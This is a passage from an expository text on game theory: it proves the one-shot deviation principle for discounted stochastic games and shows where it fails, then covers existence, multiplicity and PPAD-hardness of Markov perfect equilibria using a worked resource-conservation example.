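It remains to show that no strategy can earn more than this limit. Whatever the player does, the expected payoff in period $t$ is at most the expected value of $w(s_t) - \delta_i\, w(s_{t+1})$, because $w$ is calculated from the best choice in each state. When we add these bounds with weights $1, \delta_i, \delta_i^2, \dots$, each subtracted term cancels against the next period's first term, and only $w(s_1)$ is left. This bound also holds for strategies that depend on the whole history. A player who fixes a maximising action for each state earns exactly $w(s_1)$, so there is always a stationary best reply to stationary strategies.

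If the other players' Markov strategies depend on the date, we can add the date to the state, and the player then has a best reply that depends only on the state and the date. The case is different when opponents are still learning, because their behaviour in a given state changes with experience. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns against applying the single-player results to that case.

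### The principle and its proof

For a general strategy profile, the principle requires a check after every history. For a stationary profile, a check in every state is enough. Levy (2013), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, and Levy and McLennan (2014), in their *Corrigendum to* that paper, state it through the auxiliary game. A stationary profile $\sigma$ is an equilibrium if and only if, in every state $s$, the actions $\sigma(s)$ form a Nash equilibrium of the auxiliary game at $s$. Written out, the condition is

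$$V_i^{\sigma}(s) \;\ge\; \tilde u_i(s,b) + \delta_i \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s'\mid s,b)\, V_i^{\sigma}(s') \quad \text{for every player } i, \text{ state } s \text{ and action } b.$$

The right-hand side is the payoff from playing $b$ now and following $\sigma$ from the next period on. The condition therefore covers only a player who extracts once, whereas a player who extracts at *every* visit to Full deviates from "always conserve" many times.

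One direction is immediate, since a profitable one-shot deviation is a profitable deviation. For the other direction, suppose that a profile $\sigma$ has no profitable one-shot deviation, but that after some history $h$ player $i$ has a strategy $\tau$ that does better than $\sigma_i$ by $g > 0$. The following steps, adapted from Ray's proof to allow for chance moves, lead to a contradiction.

1. *Cut the deviation off.* Let $\tau^N$ be the plan that follows $\tau$ for $N$ periods after $h$ and then returns to $\sigma_i$. It leads to the same play as $\tau$ for $N$ periods, so the two payoffs differ only by what happens later. For large enough $N$ that difference is below $g/2$, and $\tau^N$ still beats $\sigma_i$ by more than $g/2$.
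2. *Remove the last departure.* At the start of the last of these $N$ periods, $\tau^N$ departs from $\sigma_i$ at most once more, so what remains of it is a one-shot deviation. Because the profile passes the test, the player would do at least as well from there by following $\sigma_i$. If we make this replacement after every history of that length, we get $\tau^{N-1}$.
3. *Judge the change from the start.* Seen from $h$, the replacement affects only payoffs from the last of the $N$ periods on, and these count with the fixed positive weight $\delta_i^{N-1}$. A change that does no harm then also does no harm when the player evaluates it at $h$. So $\tau^{N-1}$ is at least as good as $\tau^N$.
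4. *Repeat.* The same argument takes us from $\tau^{N-1}$ to $\tau^{N-2}$ and finally to $\tau^0$, which is $\sigma_i$ itself. So $\sigma_i$ is at least as good as $\tau^N$, which contradicts the first step.

If $\tau$ randomises, its payoff at any point is an average of the payoffs from single actions, so if no single action improves on $\sigma_i$, randomising over them does not either.

The first step uses continuity at infinity. According to notes by Dall'Ara, this holds if the total payoff is a discounted sum of per-period payoffs and a single bound covers all of them. The third step uses what Ray calls consistency. If two plans agree up to some point and differ afterwards, the player must rank them the same way at the start and at the point where they part. Ordinary discounting meets this condition because the passage of time multiplies all remaining payoffs by the same factor. The proof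 uses only player $i$'s own discount factor, so discount factors may differ across players.

Farina reaches the same conclusion for stationary profiles with a shorter proof. If $\sigma$ passes the test, applying the operator $T$ does not change the values $V_i^{\sigma}$. Only the optimal values have that property, so $\sigma_i$ is a best reply to $\sigma_{-i}$, even among strategies that use the whole history.

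In finite games we can skip the first step, because every plan has a last decision. Battigalli (2026), in *Rational Planning in Multistage Games*, considers one player with given beliefs about the others and shows that three conditions on a plan are equivalent in these games: no single change improves it, the player could find it by working backward from the end, and it is optimal from every point onward.

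With a continuum of states, finding a best reply is harder than checking one. Light (2023), in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, presents an example due to Blackwell in which states and actions are numbers between 0 and 1. The payoff is 1 when the state and action together fall in a certain set, and 0 otherwise. This set is Borel measurable, but the set of states from which the player can reach it is not, so the function that gives the best payoff in each state is not Borel measurable either. $Tw$ can then fall outside the class of functions that contains $w$. Light shows that the theory still holds if $T$ stays within a suitable class of measurable functions and some measurable rule picks a maximising action in each state. The one-shot test avoids part of this difficulty because it starts from a given strategy, whose values we can define without taking a maximum.

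### How much can small errors add up to?

In the resource game, payoffs lie between 0 and 3. With δ = 0.9, everything that happens after period $N$ can change a player's total by at most

$$3\left(0.9^{N} + 0.9^{N+1} + \cdots\right) = 30 \times 0.9^{N}.$$

This is below 0.1 for $N \ge 55$. If an infinitely long deviation gained 0.2, the same deviation stopped after 55 periods would still gain more than 0.1.

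Often we know only that a profile *nearly* passes the test, for instance because a computer has rounded the values. Suppose that no one-shot deviation gains more than ε. In the proof, removing a departure $k$ periods after the start can then cost the player up to ε at that point, or $\delta^k ε$ from the player's point of view at the start. All the removals together cost at most

$$ε + δε + δ^2 ε + \cdots = \frac{ε}{1-δ}.$$

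So no deviation gains more than ε/(1 − δ), a bound that Levy also states. This is ten times the one-shot error ε when δ = 0.9 and a hundred times when δ = 0.99. We can't improve the bound in general. If there is only one state and a player passes up an extra payoff of ε in every period, correcting this once gains ε and correcting it permanently gains exactly ε/(1 − δ).

In many games the true gain from a longer deviation is smaller than the bound. For example, suppose both players always conserve in the resource game with δ = 0.3. A player gains 0.29 by extracting once, so the bound is 0.42. A player who extracts at every opportunity gains only 0.31, because the resource is often Depleted and the opportunities are rare.

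Light uses the same sum to construct nearly optimal strategies. If the choice in every state is within ε(1 − δ) of the best one, with the future valued correctly, the strategy is within ε of the optimum. For example, at δ = 0.9, one-step errors of at most 0.01 keep the strategy within 0.1 of the optimum.

### Testing the resource game

With δ = 0.9, a player in Full who follows "both always conserve" gets 20. A player who extracts once gets 3 now and moves to Depleted, which is worth 16.36 if both players then return to conserving. The total is $3 + 0.9 \times 16.36 = 17.73$, so the deviation loses 2.27. Players have no choice in Depleted, so there is nothing to check there. By the one-shot deviation principle, no other deviation is profitable either. For instance, extracting forever yields 11.38.

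If both always extract, each gets 11.38. A player who conserves once gets 2 instead of 3, and the resource becomes Depleted anyway, so the total is $2 + 0.9 \times 9.31 = 10.38$. Again, no player gains by deviating. The table also includes the profile in which one player always conserves and the other always extracts.

| Player's plan | Opponent's plan | Follow the plan | Depart once | Depart at every visit to Full |
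|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve | Conserve | 20 | 17.73 | 11.38 |
| Extract | Extract | 11.38 | 10.38 | 7.59 |
| Conserve | Extract | 7.59 | 8.59 | 11.38 |
| Extract | Conserve | 11.38 | 12.24 | 20 |

When one player conserves and the other extracts, each has a profitable deviation. The conserver gives up 1 on every visit to Full without saving the resource, and the extractor would gain by keeping the resource Full for even one more period. The game therefore has two pure stationary equilibria at this discount factor.

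For other discount factors, mutual extraction always passes the test, because conserving alone still costs 1 and saves nothing. Mutual conservation depends on δ. Extraction gains 1 today, and its cost is that the next period starts in Depleted instead of Full. Conserving is therefore at least as good if

$$δ\,[V(F) - V(D)] \ge 1.$$

When both always conserve, $V(F) = 2/(1-δ)$, and the equation for Depleted gives $V(D) = \frac{δ}{2-δ}\,V(F)$. The difference between the two values is then

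$$V(F) - V(D) = \frac{2}{1-δ} \cdot \frac{2-2δ}{2-δ} = \frac{4}{2-δ}.$$

The condition becomes $4δ \ge 2 - δ$, or $δ \ge 0.4$. At $δ = 0.4$, a player is indifferent between conserving and extracting because both are worth 3.33.

We might expect that players with a δ below 0.4 could still conserve if they threatened something harsher than a return to normal, such as permanent extraction. In this game they can't. A player who extracts at every opportunity gets the same payoff whatever the opponent does, because the player's own extraction already depletes the resource. From Full that payoff is

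$$\frac{3(2-δ)}{(1-δ)(2+δ)}.$$

No punishment can push a deviator's payoff below this level. Permanent conservation, worth $2/(1-δ)$, is at least as good only if $2(2+δ) \ge 3(2-δ)$, which again gives $δ \ge 0.4$. Markov strategies can therefore sustain permanent conservation at every discount factor where other strategies can. This result is specific to the example, and in other games harsher threats sustain cooperation among less patient players.

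### Payoffs that break the principle

The principle can fail when the distant future matters too much. Suppose a player chooses C or D in every period and gets 1 if every choice is C, and 0 otherwise. The plan "always D" is worth 0. Changing any finite number of the D's to C still gives 0, but "always C" gives 1. Cutting this deviation off at a finite date loses the entire gain, so the first step of the proof fails.

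Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2015), in *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?*, give an example in which two players with identical payoffs take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue. Stopping at move $w$ gives both players $-1/w$ if $w$ is odd and $1/w$ if it is even, and if nobody ever stops, both get 1. Player 1 moves at odd $w$ and always continues, while player 2 moves at even $w$ and always stops, so both get 1/2. This profile passes the one-shot deviation test. If player 2 continues once at move $w$, the game ends two moves later and the payoff falls from $1/w$ to $1/(w+2)$. Player 1 does not gain by stopping either, because stopping at an odd move gives a negative payoff. But player 2 could get 1 by never stopping, even though postponing the stop for any finite number of turns lowers the payoff, and longer postponements lower it further.

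Only upward jumps of this kind can make the test fail. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove the principle for games in which players move one at a time, observe everything and face no chance moves, provided that preferences are *lower semi-continuous*. Roughly, if a player cuts an infinite plan short at later and later dates, the resulting payoffs must eventually come close to the payoff of the full plan or exceed it. The test still works if the payoff drops when the plan never ends. For example, if a player gets 1 by stopping at any date and 0 by never stopping, the player can improve on the plan "never stop" by changing a single decision. The condition is unnecessary if each player moves only finitely often, even when the game goes on forever, because each player then has a last decision.

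The one-shot test fails more thoroughly for long-run average payoffs. If players in the resource game care only about the limit of their average payoff per period, a single action has no effect on it, so every row of the table above passes the test. Yet a player who always extracts against an opponent who always conserves averages 1 and could average 2 by always conserving. Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, called the undiscounted problem "substantially more difficult" and approached it as the limit of discounted ones. This works well for a single decision maker with finitely many states and actions because, as *Markov Decision Problems* shows, some pure stationary strategy is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. Always conserving is such a strategy against an opponent who always conserves, since it is optimal for every δ from 0.4 up.

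Even with discounting, checking one deviation at a time can fail if payoffs can grow faster than discounting shrinks them. Suppose a player owes 1, and the debt grows by 20% for every period in which the player postpones repayment. With δ = 0.9, paying now costs 1, paying next period costs $0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.08$, and each further delay multiplies the cost by 1.08 again. The plan "repay at once, whatever the debt" therefore passes the one-shot test, and postponing to any definite date costs more than repaying now. But the plan isn't optimal, because a player who postpones forever never pays anything.

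Bounded payoffs exclude this example, but so does a weaker condition. Harrison (1972), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards*, allows payoffs without an upper limit as long as the difference between one period's payoff and the next period's expected payoff is bounded. Payoffs can then grow by only a limited amount per period, and discounting eventually outweighs that growth. Harrison proves that under this condition a decision maker with finitely many actions has an optimal stationary strategy. The debt example violates the condition because the amount due grows by more each period, without bound.

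Present bias breaks the consistency condition instead. Suppose that at every date a player discounts with δ = 0.9 and also multiplies all future payoffs by 1/2. Payoffs today, tomorrow and the day after then have weights 1, 0.45 and 0.405. Today, the player weights a payoff the day after tomorrow at 0.9 times a payoff tomorrow, but once tomorrow arrives, that ratio falls to 0.45.

Suppose this player faces an opponent who always conserves in the resource game. From Full, the plan "always extract" is worth $3 + 0.45 \times 9.31 = 7.19$, and conserving once lowers this to $2 + 0.45 \times 11.38 = 7.12$, so the plan passes the test. The plan "always conserve" also passes, since it is worth $2 + 0.45 \times 20 = 11$ and extracting once would yield only 10.36. With consistent preferences, any two plans that pass the test against the same opponents have the same value, so this could not happen.

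The proof already fails for a deviation of two periods. Conserving today and tomorrow, and extracting from then on, is worth 7.51 today. When tomorrow comes, the player will prefer to extract, for the same reason that conserving once looks unattractive today, so the proof would replace conserving with extracting tomorrow. But that change lowers the plan's value today from 7.51 to 7.12. If we treat the player at each date as a separate decision maker, we can still use the one-shot test to describe what the player will do at each date, but it no longer shows that the whole plan is optimal from today's point of view.

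### Hidden information

When players have hidden information, as participants in a mechanism usually do, a player may have to choose without knowing exactly what has happened. The situations a player cannot tell apart when choosing form an *information set*. A solution must then specify the player's beliefs at each information set as well as a strategy, and the one-shot deviation test compares expected payoffs under those beliefs.

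The principle can fail if beliefs are chosen carelessly. Suppose a face-down card is red or black with equal probability. A player can quit and get 0, or stay. After staying, the player can quit for 0 or bet on red, which wins 3 if the card is red and loses 1 if it is black. Staying and betting is worth 1 on average. Suppose the player plans to quit at both points and would believe, after staying, that the card is certainly black. At the second decision, the player would expect to lose 1 by betting, so quitting is right. At the first, staying and then quitting gives 0, the same as quitting at once. No single deviation looks profitable, although staying and betting would gain 1 on average under the player's initial belief.

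The player's belief about the card changed even though staying revealed nothing about it. *The One-Shot-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality* (Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth, 1996) restores the principle with a condition called *pre-consistency*. In essence, if a player's own actions can lead from one information set to a later one with positive probability, given the others' strategies, then the player's belief at the later set must follow from the belief at the earlier one by Bayes' rule. This applies even to information sets that the player would reach only by departing from the plan. In the example, the belief after staying must therefore remain 50% red. Under that belief, betting at the second decision is worth 1, so checking one deviation at a time reveals the flaw in the plan.

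This condition plays the role that consistency played in the earlier proof. It ensures that a player who evaluates a late deviation before and after learning new information reaches compatible conclusions. *A Note on the One-Deviation Property in Extensive Form Games* later identified a weaker condition, *updating consistency*, that is necessary and sufficient. If beliefs violate it, then for some payoffs a strategy has no profitable one-shot deviation but does have a profitable longer one.

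Whether we can rely on the test therefore depends on the equilibrium concept. Watson (2025) points out in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* that applied papers often invoke "Bayes' rule where applicable" without defining it, and that the weakest version of the concept does not restrict beliefs at information sets that players should not reach. Watson's proposed condition, *plain consistency*, restricts how a player updates from one information set to that player's next one. It would rule out the belief in a black card, because reaching the second decision depends on whether the player stays, not on the card's colour. Under the definition in *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Merotto and Wolitzky, 2026), Bayes' rule must hold both on and off the expected course of play, but players may adopt any common belief after an event that had probability zero.

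### Deviations by several players

The principle covers changes by one player only, so mutual extraction passes the test although both players would gain by switching to conservation together.

A one-shot test for groups would not work in general, even with discounting and bounded payoffs. Suppose that in period 1 player B can pay 1 to give player A 3, that in period 2 A can pay 1 to give B 3, and that the plan is for nobody to pay. Each payment hurts the player who makes it, so the two would never agree to only one of them. But if both pay and δ = 0.9, A gains $3 - 0.9 = 2.1$ and B gains $-1 + 2.7 = 1.7$.

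The proof fails at the step that removes the last departure. Cancelling A's payment in period 2 makes A better off but B worse off, and the pair has no single ranking of plans by which to judge whether the change is harmful. If a group agreed to maximise one fixed discounted sum, such as its members' total payoff at a common δ, it would behave like a single player and the principle would apply.

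## Does a finite game always have an equilibrium, and can it be found?

Every discounted stochastic game with finitely many players, states and actions has a Markov perfect equilibrium in stationary strategies. The players may have to randomise, there may be several equilibria, and no known method finds one quickly in every large game. Shapley had earlier proved a stronger result for two-player zero-sum games, and his proof also gives a way to calculate the solution.

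### Shapley's proof for opposed interests

In a zero-sum game, player 2 loses whatever player 1 gains. Both players use the same discount factor δ so that their discounted totals cancel. By von Neumann's minmax theorem, every one-period zero-sum game with finitely many actions has a *value*, a number such that player 1 has a mixed action that guarantees an average payoff of at least that much, and player 2 has one that keeps player 1's average payoff from exceeding it.

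Shapley put this value where the one-player calculation has a maximum. Start with a guess $w(s)$ of what each state is worth to player 1, and revise it:

$$(\Phi w)(s) = \operatorname{val}\left[u(s,a) + \delta \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s')\right],$$

where val stands for the value of the one-period game with the payoffs in brackets.

Sorin's *Discounted Stochastic Games* derives convergence from two properties of the value. Raising payoffs never lowers it, and adding a constant to all payoffs adds the same constant to the value. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state, the payoffs in brackets differ by at most $\delta d$, and so do the revised guesses. As in the one-player problem, repeated revision therefore converges from any starting guess to a single fixed point $w^*$.

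To see that $w^*$ is the value of the infinite game, suppose that in every state player 1 uses an optimal mixed action of the one-period game built from $w^*$. Whatever player 2 does, player 1's expected payoff in period $t$ is at least the expected value of $w^*(s_t) - \delta w^*(s_{t+1})$. Adding up these bounds as in the one-player proof shows that player 1 gets at least $w^*(s_1)$ in total. By the same argument, player 2 can hold player 1 to at most $w^*(s_1)$. Both strategies are stationary, and both guarantees hold even against an opponent who uses the whole history.

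For example, suppose two players each choose left or right. If both choose left, player 2 pays player 1 one unit and they play again. If both choose right, player 2 pays one unit and the game ends. If they choose differently, nobody pays and the game ends. The value $v$ satisfies

$$v = \frac{1+\delta v}{2 + \delta v}.$$

With δ = 0.9 and a first guess of 0, the revised guesses are 0.5, 0.592, 0.605 and 0.607, and they converge to $(\sqrt{481} - 11)/18$, or about 0.6073. The error shrinks much faster here than the guaranteed factor of 0.9 per round. Each player chooses left with probability about 0.39. The value is irrational even though δ and all the payoffs are rational.

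Shapley also considered games in which only one player has a choice in each state. Hansen and Nie (2025) point out in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games* that the value in the formula is then a simple maximum or minimum, so neither player needs to randomise.

### Why the argument does not carry over

When interests are not opposed, a one-period game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so no single number can replace val. For example, suppose that in the resource game with δ = 0.9 we guess values of 11.38 for Full and 9.31 for Depleted. Mutual extraction and mutual conservation are then both equilibria of the auxiliary game at Full. Extraction is worth 11.38 to each player and conservation is worth $2 + 0.9 \times 11.38 = 12.24$, so the revised guess depends on which equilibrium we pick.

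Equilibrium payoffs can also fall when the payoffs of the game rise. Suppose two players get 10 each if both cooperate and 5 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 9 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If a higher continuation value raises the lone defector's payoff to 11, mutual defection becomes the only equilibrium and both players get 5, even though no payoff in the game has fallen. This happens as soon as the lone defector's payoff passes 10, so a tiny change in continuation values can change equilibrium payoffs greatly, and the revision step then no longer brings guesses closer together.

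### The theorem of Fink and Takahashi

Fink and Takahashi proved the general theorem in 1964, in separate papers in the same volume of a Hiroshima University journal. Deng and colleagues credit only Fink, while Hansen and Nie credit both. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, adds that Fink and Takahashi worked independently.

Sorin's proof looks for a fixed point among strategies instead of values. Take any stationary profile $x$.

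1. Calculate each player's continuation values under $x$.
2. Use these values to form the auxiliary game in every state.
3. For each player and state, find all mixed actions that are best replies, in that auxiliary game, to what the others do under $x$.

Let $B(x)$ be the set of all profiles made up of these best replies. If $x$ belongs to $B(x)$, every player is using a best reply in every state.

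Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an $x$ exists if three conditions hold. First, the set of stationary profiles must be compact and convex. It is, because a profile is a finite collection of probabilities and the average of two profiles is again a profile. Second, each $B(x)$ must be non-empty and convex. This holds because, with finitely many actions, at least one is best, and any mixture of best actions is also a best reply. Third, if profiles $x_n$ converge to $x$, and profiles $y_n$ in $B(x_n)$ converge to $y$, then $y$ must belong to $B(x)$. This holds because the values $(I - \delta Q)^{-1} r$ vary continuously with the strategies, so replies that are best all along the sequence are still best in the limit.

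A profile $x$ that belongs to $B(x)$ passes the one-shot test in every state, so it is a Markov perfect equilibrium by the one-shot deviation principle. Players may have different discount factors, as in that principle.

In the resource game with δ = 0.9, suppose that both players conserve with probability $q$ whenever the resource is Full. The recursive equation gives

$$V(F) = \frac{11(3-q)}{2.9 - 1.8q^2}, \qquad V(F) - V(D) = \tfrac{2}{11} V(F).$$

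Conserving lowers a player's payoff today by 1 and keeps the resource Full if the other player also conserves. It is therefore the better reply when $0.9\,q\,[V(F) - V(D)] > 1$. When we substitute for the values, the $q^2$ terms cancel and the condition becomes $q > 29/54$, about 0.537.

When $q$ is below $29/54$, the only best reply is to extract, and when it is above $29/54$, the only best reply is to conserve. At $q = 29/54$ a player is indifferent, so every probability of conserving is a best reply, and the set of best replies is convex, as the convexity condition requires. Without the intermediate probabilities, the best reply would jump from extracting to conserving and could skip over a fixed point. The game has fixed points at $q = 0$, $q = 29/54$ and $q = 1$.

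### When players must randomise

A one-period game where only one player has a choice has a pure equilibrium, because that player can pick a best action. Turn-based stochastic games, in which at most one player has a choice in each state, also have pure equilibria when interests are opposed, as noted above. Hansen and Nie credit Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman with showing that they may not otherwise, even if there are only two players, each of whom controls a single state with two actions. The following game is of that kind, with δ = 3/4.

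| State | Who chooses | Action | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Player 1 | Keep | 1 | 0 | A |
| A | Player 1 | Pass | 0 | 3 | B |
| B | Player 2 | Keep | 3 | 1 | B |
| B | Player 2 | Pass | 0 | 0 | A |

No pure stationary profile is an equilibrium. If both players always keep, player 1 gets 4 from A but could get 9 by passing, since player 2 would then stay in B and player 1 would collect 3 every period. If player 1 always passes, player 2 also prefers to pass, to earn the 3 that comes with player 1's next pass. If player 2 always passes, player 1 prefers to keep. If player 1 always keeps, player 2 prefers to keep too, because it has no reason to return to A.

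In the only stationary equilibrium, both players randomise. Player 1 can get 4 by keeping forever. Passing is worth the same if state B is worth 16/3 to player 1, which happens when player 2 passes with probability 5/12. By the same reasoning, player 2 is indifferent when player 1 passes with probability 2/3.

*Existence of a Pure Strategy Equilibrium in Markov Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Watanabe and Yamashita, 2017) shows that a pure Markov perfect equilibrium exists in some finite-horizon games whose actions and states are whole numbers or lists of them. The result assumes that a higher action becomes more attractive when others choose higher actions and when the state is higher. It also assumes that payoffs and the chance of reaching high states increase with the state and with the others' actions. In this equilibrium, players choose higher actions in higher states. One application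 is a market in which firms set prices and invest in the appeal of their products. The assumptions must cover transitions as well as payoffs, because complementarity within each period does not guarantee complementarity in the whole game.

### Beyond finite games and ordinary discounting

Sorin notes that the same proof covers compact action sets, such as all prices between 0 and 100, if payoffs and transition probabilities are jointly continuous in the actions. Neyman reports that Fink and Takahashi had already proved their results under general compactness and continuity assumptions, so they deserve credit for this extension too.

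Sorin outlines an approximation argument for countably many states but doesn't say who devised it. We number the states and replace all those after the $n$th with a single state in which everybody gets 0 forever. The resulting game is finite, so it has a stationary equilibrium. As $n$ grows, we choose a subsequence along which the players' action probabilities converge in state 1, then a further subsequence along which they also converge in state 2, and so on. The limit is an equilibrium of the original game. This step relies on continuity at infinity, which discounting ensures when payoffs are bounded. Uncountably many states cause more serious problems.

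Neyman extends the finite theorem to games in which each player's weights on the periods can follow any pattern, provided they are nonnegative and add up to 1. Every such finite game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which a player's action depends only on the current state and on everyone's remaining weights, rescaled to add up to 1. Neyman knew of no earlier direct reference for this result.

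With ordinary discounting, the remaining weights are the same in every period after rescaling, so the equilibrium is stationary, even if players have different discount factors. If everyone weights the first 20 periods equally and ignores the rest, the remaining weights depend on how many of those periods are left, so actions may too. Neyman's proof solves for the actions and values at all dates together, using Glicksberg's version of the fixed-point theorem for infinite-dimensional sets. It does not cover the present-biased player discussed earlier, whose weights start afresh every period, because Neyman's weights are tied to calendar dates.

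The theorem assumes the weights are known. Neyman also asks for a single profile that remains approximately an equilibrium when the weights change slightly, with the same margin for error however patient the players are. Such a profile may have to depend on the history, even though Markov strategies suffice for any one set of weights.

If players care only about the long run, existence is less certain. A list of payoffs is a *uniform equilibrium payoff* if, for any given tolerance, players can approximately sustain it with a single strategy profile that is nearly an equilibrium in every sufficiently long version of the game. Vieille proved in 2000 that every finite two-player game has such a payoff. For three or more players, Neyman still described the general question as open in a 2026 paper.

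### How many equilibria?

The three fixed points found above are the only stationary equilibria of the resource game at δ = 0.9. Asymmetric ones are impossible because each player strictly prefers to conserve if the other conserves with probability above 29/54, strictly prefers not to if that probability is below 29/54, and randomises only if it equals 29/54.

| Probability of conserving in Full | Value from Full | Value from Depleted |
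|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.38 | 9.31 |
| 29/54 | 11.38 | 9.31 |
| 1 | 20 | 16.36 |

In the mixed equilibrium, the players conserve more than half the time, but their payoffs are no higher than under mutual extraction. This is because each player would do equally well by always extracting, and, as shown earlier, the payoff from always extracting does not depend on what the opponent does.

For other discount factors, the mixed equilibrium has $q = (2+\delta)/(6\delta)$. At δ = 0.4, $q$ equals 1 and the mixed equilibrium merges with mutual conservation. Below 0.4, only mutual extraction remains. As δ approaches 1, $q$ falls towards 1/2 and all three equilibria persist, so greater patience does not lead to a unique equilibrium.

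Haller and Lagunoff showed in 2000 that almost all finite stochastic games have finitely many stationary Markov perfect equilibria. Doraszelski and Escobar (2009), in *A Theory of Regular Markov Perfect Equilibria in Dynamic Stochastic Games*, give a shorter proof of a stronger result. They fix the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factors and vary the payoffs. "Almost all" means that the exceptional payoffs have volume zero, so payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution give an exceptional game with probability zero.

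Doraszelski and Escobar write the equilibrium conditions as a system of equations in the players' action probabilities. An equilibrium is *regular* if the matrix of derivatives of this system has full rank at that point. No other solution then lies arbitrarily close to it, and it moves smoothly when payoffs change slightly. For given strategies, the payoffs of the auxiliary games are an invertible linear function of the original payoffs. This lets Doraszelski and Escobar show that almost all games have only regular equilibria, using methods that Harsanyi and others developed for one-period games. Haller and Lagunoff consider permanent deviations in their proof instead of one-shot ones, which makes these methods harder to apply.

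The resource game shows both the usual and the exceptional case. Keep δ = 0.9, and let extraction pay $e$ instead of 3. Between $e = 2$ and $e = 58/11$, or about 5.27, there are three equilibria, and the mixed one has

$$q = \frac{29(e-2)}{18e}.$$

At $e = 58/11$ the mixed equilibrium merges with mutual conservation. The merged equilibrium is not regular, and any increase in $e$, however small, eliminates it. Elsewhere in the range, all three equilibria change smoothly with $e$.

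This stability matters when researchers estimate payoffs from data, since a small estimation error then leads to an equilibrium close to the true one. But it doesn't make every equilibrium a sensible basis for predictions. If $e$ rises from 3 to 4, the probability of conserving in the mixed equilibrium rises from 0.54 to 0.81, because when extraction is more tempting, the opponent must conserve more often to keep a player indifferent. Doraszelski and Escobar suggest asking which equilibrium players would reach through learning after a small change. Gradual adjustment would move them away from this mixed equilibrium, since conserving becomes strictly better as soon as both players conserve slightly more often than the equilibrium requires.

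Even a small game can have a very large, though finite, number of equilibria. Suppose chance first assigns the players to one of ten separate resources, where they play the resource game forever. They can follow any of the three equilibria at each resource, so the game has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ stationary equilibria with only 21 states, including the starting state.

The finiteness theorem also depends on stationarity. Suppose the players of the original resource game agree on a calendar that states, for each date, whether both conserve or both extract if the resource is Full. Under any calendar, the value of Full exceeds that of Depleted by at least 1.36 at every date. Preserving the resource is therefore worth at least $0.9 \times 1.36 \approx 1.22$ today, which is more than the 1 a player gains by extracting. So neither player wants to extract on a conservation date, and a player never gains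 by conserving alone on an extraction date. Every calendar is thus a Markov perfect equilibrium in date-dependent strategies, so there are uncountably many such equilibria.

Shorter periods can eliminate multiplicity in some games. We can solve a finite-horizon game backward from the last period, so it can have several equilibria only if some one-period game along the way does. *Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discrete Finite-Player and Mean-Field Games* (Höfer, Soner and Yılmaz, 2025) studies players who control how likely they are to move between states and incur a penalty that depends on how fast they move. Such games can have several equilibria when the time steps are long. If the penalty rises steeply enough with speed, the equilibrium is unique once the steps are sufficiently short, because some moves that could be worthwhile over a long step no longer justify the penalty. The resource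 game lacks this inertia, because a single extraction is certain to deplete the resource.

### Why stationary equilibria are hard to find

We can quickly check whether a stationary profile is an equilibrium by solving one set of linear equations per player and comparing the available actions in each state. This doesn't mean we can quickly find a profile that passes. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description.

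The relevant class of problems is PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced. Its defining problem, End of the Line, concerns a network of one-way links in which every point has at most one link in and one link out, so the network consists of separate paths and loops. Given a point where a path starts, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. One must exist, because the given path has to end somewhere. But we know the network only through a short program that identifies each point's neighbours, and it may have exponentially many points, so following the path to its end could take exponentially many steps.

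PPAD contains every problem that we can translate into End of the Line in polynomial time. A problem is *PPAD-hard* if we can translate every problem in PPAD into it in polynomial time, and *PPAD-complete* if it is also in PPAD. Researchers generally expect that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for PPAD-complete problems. Proving that none exists would settle the P versus NP question.

Deng and colleagues proved that finding an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Hardness follows easily because, with one state and δ = 0, the task is to find a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary one-period game, which was already known to be PPAD-complete. To show that the general problem is no harder than that, they construct a continuous function whose approximate fixed points are approximate equilibria, and reduce the search for such a point to End of the Line.

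Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, reached the same conclusion about membership in PPAD by a different method. A player's total payoff is not a linear function of a stationary strategy, because the same probabilities apply at every visit to a state. But if the player gradually changes behaviour in only one state, the payoff either stays constant or moves in one direction at a rate with positive upper and lower bounds. This property lets them use methods designed for linear payoffs and gives a short proof that an equilibrium exists.

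The one-state argument for hardness leaves open whether dynamics add difficulty. Turn-based games are trivial with a single state, so any hardness in them must come from the dynamics. Jin and colleagues showed that finding a stationary equilibrium is still PPAD-hard in turn-based games with many players, even if each player controls only one state and has non-zero payoffs in at most four states. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved hardness for two players with δ = 1/2, so the problem can be hard even when players are few and not very patient.

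Both proofs start from a problem already known to be PPAD-hard. Its input is a network of simple arithmetic gates whose outputs can feed back into their own inputs, and the task is to assign each point in the network a number between 0 and 1 so that every gate is approximately correct. In the corresponding game, each number becomes the probability that a player chooses one of two actions in some state. In the game of keeping and passing, for example, player 1 prefers to pass if player 2's probability of passing is below 5/12 and to keep if it is above, so one player's probability can control another's choice. A few states with suitable payoffs can reproduce a gate in this way, and any approximate equilibrium of the whole game then gives a solution to the network. With only two players, the payoffs a player needs for one gate can conflict with those needed for another, and Daskalakis and colleagues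 rearrange the network to avoid this.

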